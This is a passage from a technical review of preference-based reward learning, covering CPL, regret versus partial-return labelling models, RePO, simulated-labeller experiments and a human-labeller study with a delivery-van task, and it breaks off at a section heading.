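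However, the entropy bonus changes the segment statistic. If two actions are equally good and all others are much worse, the best policy takes each half the time, so each has an advantage of −0.69α instead of 0. At α = 0.1, a flawless 64-step segment with two equally good actions at every step has a total advantage of −4.4, while one with a single good action at every step has a total near 0. Under the definition of Knox and colleagues, both segments have zero regret and the labels split evenly, but CPL's formula predicts that the labeller prefers the second segment 99% of the time. The discrepancy disappears as α approaches zero.

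### What noiseless labels do to the loss

CPL uses exponentials for two unrelated purposes. The expression exp(A*/α) describes an agent whose actions are random by design, and it would appear even if the labeller never made a mistake. The logistic function is the Boltzmann assumption about the labeller's errors, and it lets CPL convert label frequencies into ratios of action probabilities.

The program also needs a measure of how noisy the labeller is. For a labeller with rationality parameter β, the coefficient in the loss should be βα instead of α. If β is unknown, a fitted reward function can compensate by changing scale, but a policy can't, because its probabilities have to sum to one. In the example above, with one state, two actions and α = 1, a labeller with β = 2 prefers the better action 88% of the time. If the program uses β = 1, the trained policy also takes that action 88% of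 the time, although the optimal policy takes it 73% of the time.

Hejna and colleagues examine consistent labels in an example with one state and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The labels compare only a₁ with a₂. If a₁ wins c₁ times and a₂ wins c₂ times, the loss is lowest when

α log [ π(a₁) / π(a₂) ] = log( c₁ / c₂ )

When a₁ wins three times as often as a₂ and α = 1, the policy takes a₁ three times as often as a₂. At α = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, it takes a₁ about 59,000 times as often. If a₂ never wins, the ratio is infinite, the same failure that consistent labels cause in DPO.

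Long segments make this worse. A segment's score is a sum of log-probabilities, so it goes to minus infinity if the probability of any one action goes to zero. A flexible policy can therefore fit a noiseless label perfectly by ruling out a single action from the rejected segment, even if that action was the only good one. Boltzmann labels limit this because some labels for the same pair would favour the rejected segment, and the loss on those labels would be very large if the policy had ruled out one of its actions.

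The labels also don't determine the probability of a₃. If a₁ and a₂ win equally often, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give the same loss, although the second policy mostly takes the unlabelled action. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ below 1, which favours policies that give the labelled actions more probability. With α = 1, λ = 0.5 and one win for each labelled action, the loss is 1.76 for the first policy and 2.85 for the second. Consistent labels can still drive a rejected action's probability to zero.

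### The 2023 benchmark

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. For each task, they collected 2,500 episodes from policies with success rates from 16% to 60% and cut 64-step segments from them. They computed regret labels using values from an oracle, a separate agent trained to succeed every time. The "dense" datasets contained comparisons of every pair among 2,500 segments, and the "sparse" ones contained 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 segments.

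CPL's main competitor, P-IQL, fits a reward function using the partial-return model of preferences, then trains a policy on it with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. With the robot's state as numerical input, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse labels, and better still with dense labels. With camera images as input, CPL did better than P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one when labels were dense, and the two were mostly comparable when labels were sparse. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and had 9.6 million.

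This benchmark compared training procedures more than segment statistics. Because the labels followed regret, P-IQL's fitted reward approximated the optimal advantage, and using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Hejna and colleagues extend that result to entropy-regularised agents. They expect regret labels to help P-IQL, because the advantage is an easy reward to learn from. CPL's lead therefore probably came from skipping the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

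The benchmark didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption about noise either. The labels appear to have been noiseless, because dense labelling in effect ranked all the segments, and a ranking contains no conflicting labels. CPL still worked, but two choices limited the damage that consistent labels can do. Its policies had a fixed amount of randomness, so they couldn't become certain of one action, and the reported score was the peak of the averaged learning curve, before overfitting set in.

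Even an oracle's regret is hard to measure. Hejna and colleagues compared several estimation methods that are equivalent in theory and found that they gave different results in practice. They used the one whose results usually agreed best with the others. They also had to modify the tasks so that the robot could see its goal.

### Whose future the labeller imagines

Regret measures an action by what an optimal agent could achieve afterwards, but a labeller may have a different continuation in mind. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, score an action by how the policy that produced the segment would continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use what the labeller expects to happen next, correctly or not.

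Suppose a robot can cross a river by a narrow bridge or take a longer road. An optimal robot would lose 4 on the bridge, and any robot loses 8 on the road. The robot in the clips is unsteady and would lose 12 on the bridge on average. The labeller has noticed the unsteadiness but underestimates it, and expects the robot to lose 6 there. Each clip shows only the first step, which causes no loss.

| Imagined continuation | Score of a segment | Bridge | Road | Preferred |
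|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (CPL) | Σ [ Q*(s, a) − V*(s) ] | 0 | −4 | Bridge |
| The policy π that made the segment (policy-labeled) | Σ [ Q^π(s, a) − V*(s) ] | −8 | −4 | Road |
| The labeller's expectation V (bootstrapped return) | Σ r(s, a) + V(end) | −6 | −8 | Bridge |

If the labeller expected a loss of 10 on the bridge, bootstrapped return would favour the road and disagree with CPL instead.

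Cho and colleagues use "regret" only for the shortfall V* − Q^π. Knox and colleagues define regret as V* − Q*, which gives the same actions the same score whichever policy took them.

### Labellers with mistaken beliefs

Regret labels are misleading if the labeller misunderstands the environment. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure in a grid. The treasure is six steps to the robot's right, and a wall is one step to its left (these distances are invented). Each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

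A labeller who knows the map prefers B, because B has a regret of 0 and A has a regret of 2. But if the labeller mistakenly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the treasure, they will think A leaves the robot one step from the treasure and prefer A. A program that uses the correct map and treats this label as a comparison of regret must infer that something valuable lies on the left.

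Bootstrapped return models the labeller's goal and belief separately by fitting a reward r and an expectation V. The wrap-around labeller scores A at −1 − 1 = −2 and B at −2 − 4 = −6. The program can fit this preference with a high V at the left wall, without changing r. Comparisons of segments that end in the same state help it separate r from V, because V cancels and only r remains.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that any pair (r, V) that reproduces all of a labeller's preferences contains a reward function that expresses the labeller's goals. They assume that the labeller ranks segments by imagining how each would continue, and that the effects of a segment eventually wear off in the imagined future. Their proof covers any labeller who chooses the better segment more than half the time, including one who always does, so the labels don't have to be noisy.

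This seems to conflict with the gambling task, where noiseless partial return labels couldn't distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. The results differ because Marklund and Van Roy allow segments of any length. If the gamble can be repeated, a segment with one win and one loss of 10 totals 1 when the prize is 11 and −1 when it is 9, while two safe choices total 0, so one noiseless label comparing these segments distinguishes the two prizes. They note that with short segments, a program may still need the logistic form of the errors.

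In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two labellers had the same goal, but only one had the wrap-around belief. Both labelled three-step segments with Boltzmann noise. The program needed about 15,000 labels from either labeller to recover the reward with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably, and using pairs with a common end state sped it up. This fits the earlier calculation of how much information one label provides, since a large gap in V makes the label almost certain whatever r is. The simulated labellers followed the fitted model exactly, so the experiment tests recovery of the reward but not whether the model describes how people choose.

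Setting V to zero everywhere turns bootstrapped return into partial return, so the method also works for partial return labels. If the labels follow regret, the program can again set V to zero and fit the optimal advantage as the reward, provided the labeller's beliefs are correct. If those beliefs are wrong, none of the methods is safe. Unlike CPL, the method also requires training an agent on r after learning it.

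Bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a robot can score higher because it started in a better place. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a version in which the labeller's expectation is the true optimal value V*. Under that version, a robot that starts two steps from the treasure and walks two steps away scores −2 − 4 = −6, while a robot that starts ten steps away and walks two steps towards the treasure scores −2 − 8 = −10. A labeller following this model would prefer the first robot, even though every move it made was a mistake.

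### Judging an action by the policy behind it

Cho and colleagues address datasets that mix segments from several policies. A skilled policy may do well after an action that leads a less skilled one into trouble. If the data doesn't record which policy produced each segment, a program may treat the difference as randomness in the environment and learn an inaccurate model of the task. The researchers therefore label each segment with the policy that produced it.

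Their main theorem states that, for an entropy-regularised agent,

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = α D(s, a)

where D adds up the divergence between π and the optimal policy over the states that π would go on to visit. The score of one step is therefore

α [ log π*(a|s) − D(s, a) ]

The log-probability is CPL's score. The new term lowers an action's score if the policy that chose it would behave badly afterward. Calculating D exactly would require simulating many continuations from every step, so Cho and colleagues use the next L steps of the segment as a single sample and average over them. With L = 0, the method reduces to CPL.

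Taken literally, the policy-labeled score counts some mistakes many times. Suppose a policy without any entropy bonus acts optimally for 63 steps and then makes a mistake that lowers the return by 1. Ordinary regret is 1. But the mistake also lowers Q^π at every earlier step, so Q^π is 1 below V* at all 64 steps and the total is −64. Nobody has shown that people judge clips this way, and averaging over L steps reduces the effect without removing it.

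Cho and colleagues used the same six MetaWorld tasks and again took regret labels from an oracle. Some datasets came from one policy, and others mixed clips from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. The table averages the reported success rates, in percent, over the six tasks. "Imitation" means copying the preferred segments.

| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | Policy-labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
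| One policy, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

The policy-labeled method has the best average in every row, but it beats P-IQL in only 14 of the 24 individual comparisons. Much of its lead comes from the bin-picking task, where it succeeds 84% of the time on the mixed, sparse data, compared with 48% for P-IQL.

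CPL's results are more surprising because it had usually beaten P-IQL in 2023, but here its average is below P-IQL's and even below imitation's in every row. Cho and colleagues skipped a step that Hejna and colleagues had used to make the oracle's values more accurate, and they warn that their labels may be noisier. They also used full-length episodes. Every method received the same labels, so these choices don't make the comparison unfair, but they mean that the ranking of CPL and P-IQL depends on data preparation.

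The labels also appear to follow the rival theory. Cho and colleagues say they aimed to follow CPL's labelling procedure, with an oracle that succeeds every time. That procedure measures an action by its optimal continuation and ignores the policy that made the clip. If so, the policy-labeled method won on labels that didn't follow its model. The added term may help for another reason, such as steering the policy away from behaviour that is rare in good data.

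### Regret-based Preference Optimization

Kim and colleagues adapted the policy-labeled score to language models in Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). They replace the entropy bonus with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. The score of an output o after a context q is

α [ log ( π*(o|q) / π_ref(o|q) ) − D(q, o) ]

The logarithm is DPO's score. D again measures how far the policy μ that generated the response would depart from optimal behaviour in later steps. As before, the program uses its own policy π in place of π*, and it estimates −D as the average of log(π/μ) over the remaining steps of the response.

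Because μ doesn't change during training, its probabilities only add a fixed number to the gap between two responses. A simplified version, RePO_det, leaves them out, so developers can use it on datasets that don't include μ. RePO_det's score is DPO's score plus the average log-probability of the remaining steps under the policy being trained.

Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on two kinds of labels. For general chat, they built about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs from the responses of four other Qwen models. For mathematics, they generated eight solutions per problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave about 69,000 pairs. The table shows win rates on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, as judged by a language model, and accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, all in percent. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is based on a psychological theory in which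 losses weigh more than gains.

| Method | Arena-Hard, 1.7B / 4B | GSM8K, 1.7B / 4B | MATH, 1.7B / 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.4 / 44.5 | 77.3 / 87.9 | 53.4 / 56.7 |
| IPO | 21.9 / 47.8 | 79.5 / 88.9 | 51.8 / 58.4 |
| KTO | 30.4 / 63.9 | 79.7 / 90.8 | 54.4 / 67.4 |
| RePO | 27.1 / 60.1 | 80.5 / 90.6 | 54.5 / 65.5 |
| RePO_det | 26.6 / 59.9 | 80.7 / 91.1 | 54.8 / 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO in every column, but KTO beats RePO on Arena-Hard at both sizes and on MATH at the larger one. On another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the smaller RePO model leads with a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6%, against 34.7% for KTO and 23.9% for DPO. The size of RePO's lead over DPO also depends on the DPO run. In a later experiment in the same paper, the 4B DPO model scores 63.7% on MATH instead of 56.7%, while RePO's score is unchanged, which reduces RePO's lead from about nine points to two.

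In the later experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and labelled the cut versions as worse than the originals. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the 1.7B DPO model's GSM8K accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that RePO already favours finished solutions. The result is good evidence about what the training objective does, but it doesn't test their claim that people judge unfinished reasoning less favourably, because a rule produced the added labels.

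### What a better score can establish

These benchmarks can show that a training objective is useful, but they are weak evidence about how people label, because a method's score also depends on its optimiser, regularisation and data quality, and the labels usually didn't come from people. The labels in the 2023 MetaWorld tests were constructed to follow regret, so CPL's success there couldn't confirm that human labels do. RePO's mathematics labels indicate whether an answer is correct. For complete solutions to the same problem, partial return and regret, as Knox and colleagues define it, give the same noiseless label, so RePO's gains there aren't evidence for one statistic over the other.

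The 2025 results also show that a method can do well when it assumes the wrong statistic. The labels were based on regret, but P-IQL, which assumes partial return, had higher average success rates than CPL, which assumes regret. Inferring the labelling process from those success rates would have given the wrong answer.

Hejna and colleagues ran one test with human labels, on simulated walking and hopping robots from the D4RL benchmark. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 labels, so they first trained a model to predict the person's choice between two whole segments, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. Preference Transformer fits a reward with a transformer network before reinforcement learning. "Expert" and "replay" refer to the source of the robot data, and higher scores are better.

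| Method | Walker, expert | Walker, replay | Hopper, expert | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL has a large lead on one dataset and is far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on the second because a single person labelled it using rules planned in advance, so the labels may not have followed regret. That is plausible, but they didn't check how well regret predicted the labels in either dataset. A direct check would compare how well each statistic predicts human labels left out of training, especially on pairs like the bridge and the road, where the statistics predict different preferences.

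## Experiments with simulated labellers

With a simulated labeller, the experimenter knows which statistic the labels follow and how errors arise, which nobody knows for certain when the labels come from people. The experimenter chooses a true reward function and a preference model, and a program uses them to label pairs of segments. The learner receives only the labels and fits its own reward function to them. An agent then trains on that function, and the experimenter scores the agent on the true reward.

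With simulated labellers, an experimenter can change the statistic, the noise or the learner's assumptions one at a time. But the results show only what would follow if people labelled in a given way, not whether people label that way. The main experiments described here date from 2021 and 2022 and use small grids and simulated robots, so their effect sizes may not carry over to current reward models.

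### A hundred delivery grids

Knox and colleagues used simulated labellers to test whether partial return or regret produces more useful labels when the learner assumes the correct preference model. They generated 100 deterministic grids, from 5 × 3 to 10 × 15 cells, in which an agent makes a delivery. Each grid had one cell that ended the episode in success and other randomly placed cells that gave a penalty, gave a small reward or ended the episode in failure. Segments began in a random state and continued for three random actions. One labeller ranked pairs of segments by partial return and another ranked the same pairs by regret. For each labeller, a learner fitted the matching preference model to the labels.

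A policy counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. The table gives the number of grids, out of 100, in which each learner reached that level.

| Labels | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

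Learning from 300 regret labels succeeded more often than learning from 3,000 partial return labels. The paper doesn't specify whether this result comes from noiseless or Boltzmann labels, but it reports that regret did better at every dataset size in both conditions. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and the two exceptions used only three labels each.

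Regret also won in the noiseless condition, where neither labeller made any errors, so less random labels can't be the only reason for its lead. With noise, setting β = 1 for both labellers doesn't give them the same error rate, because the gap between two segments' scores is different under partial return and regret. In the earlier example of walking towards or away from a goal, the better segment won 50% of the labels under partial return and 98% under regret.

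Both learners always fitted a Boltzmann model, even to noiseless labels, so Knox and colleagues did not have to choose another setting. This works because the fitted reward can grow until the model predicts almost no errors. The growth does no harm here because the agent only maximises the fitted reward.

The significance tests compare the two statistics under the same noise, so they don't measure how much noise hurts either one. A side experiment in an early version of the paper gives some idea of this effect for regret. In each of 30 grids, a learner estimated regret directly from 3,000 labelled pairs, and its agent took the action with the lowest estimated regret. The agent was near-optimal in 26 grids with noiseless labels and in 22 with Boltzmann labels. Noise seems to have hurt performance, as expected, but a difference of four grids could easily be due to chance.

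The datasets in the main comparison also gave partial return some advantage, because they included segments that continued past the end of an episode, and such segments determine the constant in the fitted reward. Without those segments, partial return did worse and regret did about as well as before.

### Longer segments, swapped labels and gambles

Regret's advantage over partial return depends partly on segments being short. Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 grids. With noiseless labels, regret was clearly better at lengths of up to three steps, but at 20 steps the two statistics gave similar results and partial return was sometimes slightly better. The rank correlation between segment length and success averaged 0.80 for noiseless partial return and 0.25 for noiseless regret, and the latter was not statistically significant. Longer segments probably help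 partial return because they include more of the consequences of their own early decisions.

Each learner was also trained on labels based on the other's statistic. Each did best on labels that matched its assumption, but assuming partial return when the labels followed regret hurt performance less than the reverse. The smaller loss is consistent with the proof that the exact optimal advantage works as a reward. The grid example suggests why the reverse is worse. A partial return labeller reports a tie between walking towards the goal and walking away from it, and a learner that interprets this as a tie in regret must infer that the goal isn't worth reaching.

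Another experiment used 5 × 5 grids to test the earlier theorem about gambles. A safe cell paid 50, and a risky cell paid either a prize or a loss with equal probability. Each learner received 3,000 labelled pairs. Regret labels led to near-optimal behaviour in all ten grids under every combination of prize and loss, with and without noise. The table shows how many of the ten grids the partial return learner solved.

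| Prize / loss | Average value of gamble | Better choice | Noiseless | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | Safe | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | Gamble | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | Nearly equal | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | Safe | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the learner can't have inferred the size of the rewards from the noise, although it looks that way. For that, the labeller would have to prefer the safe cell to the prize by mistake, and at β = 1 that happens less than once in 10²⁰ labels. The noise must have changed the fit in some other way. A learner that always headed for the safe cell, whatever the prize, would produce exactly the results in the Boltzmann column.

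The results in the noiseless column are also odd. A noiseless labeller ranks the segments identically in the second and fourth rows, but the correct choices are opposite. A learner that had only guessed wrong about the gamble should therefore have solved one of the two, so something besides the ambiguity must have gone wrong. The experiment supports the theorem about regret, but it is poor evidence about how noise affects learning under partial return.

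### Accurate on the labels, wrong in action

*B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark, supplied a set of simulated teachers that later experiments borrowed. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, adapted its formula, in which a labeller scores a trajectory of H steps as

score = β Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ

and then chooses between two trajectories with logistic probability. An "oracle" has β = ∞ and γ = 1. The other teachers each depart from it in one way.

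| Teacher | Setting | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Boltzmann noise |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of labels | Constant-flip noise |
| Myopic | γ = 0.99 | The statistic: in 100 steps, the first reward counts 37% as much as the last |
| Skip | Gives no label if both trajectories score below a threshold | Which pairs have labels |

The tasks used simulated robot arms. Tien and colleagues took an expert policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and labelled every pair of the resulting trajectories. They then fitted a neural network reward model to the labels and trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps. Results were poor even without label noise. The table shows averages of three runs with 52,326 labels.

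| Task | Test labels predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance from the mouth. Both rules predict nearly all the labels, but an agent that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the training data contained few examples to correct the error.

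Label noise made this kind of failure worse. Tien and colleagues report that policies performed far worse with the stochastic and skipping teachers than with the oracle, although test accuracy stayed high and was at least as good as with the oracle. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. A developer who checked only how well the reward model predicted new labels would have missed the problem.

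The stochastic teacher mislabelled only 2.7% of pairs in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the large one, because the two trajectories in most pairs had very different returns. By comparison, Boltzmann noise reversed a third of the labels in the 2026 scaling-law test. Even the teacher's low error rate appeared to be enough to harm the policies, which got worse with more noisy labels although the share of errors hardly changed.

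The learner assumed partial return with β = 1, which matched the stochastic teacher exactly but not the oracle. In theory, the stochastic labels carried extra information about the sizes of the differences in return between segments. The oracle's labels still produced better policies, so a correct noise model evidently doesn't guarantee a better result when a flexible network can fit the labels in many different ways.

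Tien and colleagues located the errors in the feeding task by measuring the distance between learned and true rewards, which is zero when the two are equivalent. On the training trajectories, the reward learned from stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from oracle labels (0.136 versus 0.165). It was further away on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 versus 0.130), so the noise mostly damaged the reward function outside the labelled data. They also argue that noisy rewards cause a larger shift away from the training data. Their estimates support this in three of four settings, but in the reaching task with the large dataset, the shift was slightly smaller with noise.

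### The cost of a wrong β

Learners that can fit a reward of any scale can ignore β, because the scale absorbs it. A learner that chooses among a fixed list of candidate rewards can't do this, so a wrong β changes how much weight it gives each label. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied the second case in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their learner began with 1,000 candidate reward functions for a grid world, updated their probabilities after five pieces of feedback, and planned using the average reward. The feedback was comparisons, demonstrations or decisions about when to stop a robot.

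One version of the learner assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from a calibration round, in which the simulated person gave feedback on four known reward functions. The calibrated learner did far better when the person was much noisier than β = 1 implies, and came close to a learner that knew the true β. Assuming β = 1 did comparatively little harm when the person was more reliable than that. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a developer who can't estimate β should guess too low rather than too high.

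The earlier cleaning robot example shows why overconfidence is dangerous. Suppose the penalty c for breaking a cup is either 0 or 16, and the learner initially considers both equally likely. The labeller compares a clip in which the robot cleans 8 extra metres and breaks a cup with a clip in which it does neither. The true penalty is 16, but the labeller mistakenly prefers the first clip. The robot must then decide whether to take a shortcut that cleans 4 extra metres and breaks a cup.

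| Assumed β | Probability that c = 0 | Expected value of shortcut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | −3.7 | Avoids it |
| 0.1 | 69% | −1.0 | Avoids it |
| 1 | 99.97% | +4.0 | Takes it and loses 12 |

If the labeller's β is 0.1, this mistake happens 31% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives it a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so it treats the label as almost certainly correct. If the label had been correct, the two cautious robots would have missed a gain of 4. Caution loses less here partly because of the stakes in the example, and it could lose more with other stakes.

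Ghosal and colleagues prove three general results behind the asymmetry. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates at any assumed β, so a low value doesn't rule it out. The learner becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β. Assuming noiseless labels is the most extreme way of overestimating β, and under that assumption one wrong label eliminates the true reward.

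The advice to err on the low side when estimating β applies to interpreting feedback, but it can fail when the learner also chooses what to ask. In one simulation, the person was very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, and its poor choice of questions accounted for much of its loss. Even when a person has the same β for every kind of feedback, the most informative kind depends on β. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, but less informative when it was high.

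### When the errors are systematic

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how a learner performs when it mistakes a bias, which pushes choices in a consistent direction, for Boltzmann noise, which scatters them around the best option. They simulated people with one of seven biases, such as short-sighted planning or exaggerated fear of losses, in 20 random tasks with 64 candidate rewards each. The data were demonstrations, so the results apply only indirectly to preference labels.

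A learner that knew the person's bias usually inferred the reward well. With enough data and a suitable strength of bias, all but one of the biases allowed better inference than perfectly rational behaviour did. A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 did much worse, and this loss was far larger than the differences among the biases. It would sometimes have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial guess.

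Suppose a person plans only four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for the plan to reach. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one, or larger. More demonstrations of the same kind strengthen the mistake. Chan and colleagues found that a learner often avoided most of the damage if it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. Assuming a slightly different form of short-sightedness also helped.

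Ghosal and colleagues are more favourable to the Boltzmann model. In their simulations, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations by short-sighted people and by people who cared mainly about the most intense moment. It didn't help with over-optimistic or over-pessimistic people, and a large gap often remained between the fitted model and the true model of the bias. The two papers are compatible because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, and a lower β makes the learner give less weight to misleading evidence. This limits the resulting errors but doesn't recover the information that a correct model of the bias would extract.

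Chan and colleagues also found that Boltzmann behaviour with β = 10 revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour, which appears to conflict with the robot-arm results. But their learner was given β and calculated the exact probability of every candidate on a short list, so it could use the information in Boltzmann errors. The neural network in the robot-arm experiments could fit those errors incorrectly in far more ways.

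Ghosal and colleagues ended with a small test on seven people. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions, and the controls were deliberately made difficult for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The experimenters had designed the comparisons to be easy and told people which reward to pursue, so this accuracy doesn't show how reliable people are when they judge by their own preferences.

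## Experiments with human labellers

Testing whether people's preferences follow partial return or regret requires computing both, and both depend on the labeller's reward function. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward function, checked that they understood it, and then asked which segments they preferred.

### A delivery van and 143 people

The participants compared short drives by a van on a 10 × 10 map. The van earns 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move costs 1 for fuel on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A roadblock costs another 1, and a coin earns 1, so a coin at best offsets the fuel for that move. If the van drives into a house or the edge of the map, it stays where it is and still pays for fuel.

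The instructions gave every amount in dollars and described the goal as making the most money, so participants didn't have to learn the words "reward" and "return". They first drove the van on practice maps that each introduced one or two rules, and then for two episodes on the map used for labelling. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues left out the "can't tell" answers.

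Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers in the United States with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%, and paid each $5. They excluded 58 people who scored too low on a test of the rules after the labelling. They excluded another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. The remaining 50 people had given 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs.

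Knox and colleagues chose the pairs from nearly 30 million possible ones and deliberately included many in which partial return and regret favour different segments. This sharpens the comparison between the two statistics, but it makes the average results a poor guide to how well either would predict labels on ordinary pairs.

### What the losses mean

Knox and colleagues measured how well each preference model predicted the labels, using the true reward function and the same cross-entropy loss that learners minimise. Every model had Boltzmann noise, and they used tenfold cross-validation to fit its scale and test the predictions. The regret and partial return models therefore used different statistics but the same form of noise.

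| Preference model | Average loss per label | Forecaster with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (0.5 for every pair) | 0.693 | Right 50% of the time |
| Partial return | 0.620 | Right 69% of the time |
| Regret | 0.573 | Right 74% of the time |
| Start value, partial return and end value, freely weighted | 0.548 | Right 76% of the time |

The last column converts each loss into an equivalent success rate, which is not a measured accuracy. A forecaster who picked a favourite in every pair, gave it a 74% chance and was right 74% of the time would have a loss of 0.573. The regret model's own success rate may be lower, because its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for some pairs and close to 0.5 for others. Answers of "same" also raise the loss, because none of these models can predict a tie outright and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.693.

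The average loss per label is 0.620 under partial return and 0.573 under regret. Over 1,812 labels, this small difference makes the dataset about e⁸⁵ times as probable under regret. That ratio exaggerates the evidence, because the labels come from only 50 people and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but chance is still not a plausible explanation for the difference. The regret model's loss is only 17% lower than that of guessing, so it often doesn't help much in predicting the label for a single pair.

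### Same partial return, different labels

Another test in the same study needs no assumption about noise. Knox and colleagues took all the pairs in which the first segment's partial return was exactly 1 lower than the second's. If people ranked segments by partial return, where the vans started and finished should make no difference within this group. But people chose the first segment more often the more it improved its van's position compared with the second. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), and it was just as clear among pairs whose partial returns differed by 2. No other difference had enough informative pairs for a test.

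The weights fitted in the table's freely weighted model show how much each part of regret affected people's preferences. Regret gives weights of −1, 1 and 1 to the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state, while partial return gives 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, or −0.53, 1 and 0.94 when scaled to give the partial return a weight of 1. So people cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way, but they adjusted for a good starting position only about half as much as regret does.

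The fitted weights depart systematically from the regret model. Suppose two vans both drive perfectly, one from a position worth 45 and the other from a position worth 35, and each spends 3 on fuel. Both segments have zero regret, so the regret model predicts a tie, but the fitted weights give the better-placed van an 80% chance of being preferred. The regret theorem requires perfect segments to tie even when one starts from a better position, and if these weights are right, people's labels violate that condition. The problem disappears when both segments start in the same state.

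The weights also give a rough estimate of the noise. If two segments differ only in partial return, the fitted model gives the better one a 58% chance of being preferred when the difference is $1 and an 85% chance when it is $5.

Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, but fitted its size to the data. To their surprise, it didn't lower the loss of any model. This may be because they had already removed the people whose mistakes it would explain. According to the fitted weights, a Boltzmann labeller should prefer hitting a sheep less than once in a million comparisons, but 35 of the 85 people who passed the test did so at least once and were excluded. The 1,812 labels are therefore weak evidence about the noise in unfiltered labels, and the excluded people's answers suggest that this noise isn't purely Boltzmann.

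### Policies learned from the labels

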